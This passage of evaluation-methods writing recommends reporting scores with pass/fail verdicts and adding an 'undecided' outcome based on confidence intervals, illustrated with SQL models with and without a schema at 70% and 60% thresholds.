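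Evaluators should report the score with the verdict, because recoveries of 89% and 91% are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of a 90% threshold. They can also add a third outcome, "undecided", for when the data are insufficient. A model would pass if its whole confidence interval lay above the required rate, fail if the whole interval lay below it, and otherwise be undecided, which more examples could settle. With the exact intervals for the SQL models and a required rate of 70%, the no-schema model would fail and the schema model would be undecided. At 60%, the schema model would pass and the no-schema model would be undecided.
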